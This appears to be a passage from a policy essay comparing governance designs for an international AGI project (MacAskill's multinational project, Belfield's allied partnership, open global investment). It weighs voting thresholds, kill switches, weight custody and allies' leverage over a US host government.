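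The result changes if two-thirds means two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. Before anyone else had bought in, the United States would need the support of every other founder, because its 52 percent and their combined 15 percent add up to 67 percent, barely above the required 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could then block the change. A negotiator could easily overlook this difference in wording.

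The founders' separate vote protects the other countries much better. Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five more, and any four of the other eight could block it. The four other English-speaking countries could do this on their own, and so could the four chip suppliers. The United States has its own veto in every case, because all the other countries together have at most 48 percent of the votes.

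In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) says he has become more hesitant about such a project. He now thinks that software alone may speed up AI research less than he feared, and that ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to solve alignment. He still tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives.

The US government might not want to join. MacAskill thinks allies could offer it money, researchers and secure supplies of chips, and could threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival project. He concedes that many of these threats seem very unlikely today. They would become more credible if leaders believed that superintelligence was close, but he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. In that case, the best argument for joining would be sharing the cost.

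### An allied partnership without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield asks less of the United States, proposing a public-private partnership that Washington leads and democratic allies contribute to. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several partner countries. Partners that pay more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. He admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

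The partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model to a high safety standard. If that worked, they would repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. Eventually, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership. Private labs would then join it or work on smaller models, so the partnership could become a centralized project without a law banning anyone's training runs.

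Belfield ranks this plan, a private project and a national one from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven desirable properties.

| Property | What it means | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot take the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | The project tests its AI rigorously before using it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
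| Non-adversarial | It doesn't set off a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It doesn't provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its leaders are unlikely to use AI to manipulate people or erode democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties, but adding up the ranks would be a mistake, because they don't show how large the gaps are and a project that never happens has none of the other six properties. The rankings are also his own judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate.

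He gives the project his top mark for avoiding misuse partly because it would include several decision-makers. That is hard to reconcile with his later prediction that the American government would make the decisions and only notify or consult the others, since voting could produce gridlock or leave Washington outvoted. The companies would be in the same position as the allies, so even the dual veto would disappear.

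Allies would still have what Belfield, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, calls "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, complain while they were members and leave if nobody listened. They could also see some of what the project was doing, because a project that needs money from several parliaments has to explain itself in public and would struggle to start a large training run without its partners finding out. That would make abuse harder to hide, but those in charge could order it just as easily.

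The weights could stay at the cluster in the United States, under American guard, while people in member countries used the models remotely. Or the project could send copies to licensed companies or agencies in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to nuclear power stations. Copies would strengthen an ally's threat to leave, because the ally would keep a working model.

The three designs differ most in what would happen if the host government stopped following the agreement.

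| | Open global investment | Multinational project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Shareholders around the world | Member states, with some shares for companies and other countries | Whoever the participating governments and companies agree on |
| Independent veto holders | Two, the company and the host government, or three if foreign governments jointly control a kill switch | The US alone on ordinary decisions. On major ones, up to three: the US and two separate groups of four other founders | One, the US government |
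| Custody of the weights | The company, perhaps with copies abroad | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine can unlock them | A cluster under American guard, perhaps with copies at licensed bodies in each country |
| If the host ignores the rules | Investors sue, and other governments seize assets on their territory | Other founders use kill switches and refuse to unlock the weights | Allies stop contributing and keep any copies they have |

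### Whether outsiders could restrain a host state

Britain has already tried a partnership like this. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them the bomb after the war. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later, Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation. The law's drafters had not known of the agreement. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and had to build its own bomb.

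In a more recent case, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defense missiles, although Turkey had invested more than a billion dollars in the programme. Turkish factories went on making some parts until Lockheed Martin found other suppliers. The United States could therefore remove a partner at once but needed some time to replace its products. A chip supplier would have roughly the same leverage over an AGI project.

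Chips already in a data center keep working when an ally stops supplying new ones. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines that print advanced chips, production would suffer over the following months and years. That would seriously set back a project that still needed several more generations of hardware, but it would have little effect on a President who had a finished AGI and enough chips to run it. Japan and South Korea would also hesitate to threaten to cut off supplies, because they rely on American forces for their defense.

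A kill switch would act much faster. Bostrom describes one in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries had keys and the data centers needed four messages, any six countries could halt them by withholding their messages, but no single country could. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches, though he suspects the United States might not accept this. As a milder alternative, he suggests each founding country could own a fixed fraction of the chips.

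The host would physically control the half of the data centers on its territory, and its engineers could try to remove a switch before other countries noticed. A switch built into the chips would be harder to remove. But an American company would probably design those chips, and the US government could order it to leave a way around the switch. The other founders would need to keep inspecting both the design and the finished chips.

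Dividing the encrypted weights has a similar weakness. It protects a stored copy well, but the weights have to be decrypted inside the chips for the model to run. A host that broke into its own data center's secure hardware might be able to copy the weights while the model was running.

The half of the data centers outside the United States could be a stronger deterrent than either device. In MacAskill's plan, any six founders can unlock the weights, and the United States need not be one of them. If it seized the half on its soil, the eight other founders could run the same model on the rest. The President would then have a rival with about as much computing power, instead of a monopoly. The allies could also run the model without provocation, so an American negotiator would probably object to this unlocking rule before objecting to the kill switches.

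These proposals require allies who are willing to say no. If the President needs five of the eight other founders to approve an abusive change, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least five approve is about 1 in 2,300. If each is so dependent on American protection or trade that its chance of approving is 60 percent, the chance that at least five approve is about 59 percent. Adding members helps much less than finding members that are independent enough to oppose the United States.

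Foreign shareholders in AGI Corp would be in a weaker position than treaty members. A federal committee already reviews foreign investment in the United States, and it can limit investors' voting rights and access to information. If the government took the company, a court might award them the market value of their shares, but they would not get their votes back. The government could also restrict the product without touching the shares. Under the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees from the model, and a foreign shareholder would have had no better claim to use it. American shareholders would have more influence in Washington, and they would oppose a seizure to protect the share price. But the share price would also give them a reason to oppose a halt, just as a stake would give the government one.

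Foreign governments might not want to stop every abuse. They would have good reason to resist a President who used the AI against them. If he used it only to track his opponents at home, some would call this an internal American matter, especially if they were receiving cheap access and dividends. The founders in MacAskill's proposal could write limits on such uses into the model's basic goals, but they would have to agree on them before the danger appeared.

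The allies have the most bargaining power before the first large training run, when the project still needs their money, chip equipment and data center sites. MacAskill's interim terms could last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and by the time of the main renegotiation the United States might no longer need anything from the allies. An ally that wants a real veto should insist on the foreign data centers and its part of the weights before it ships the equipment.
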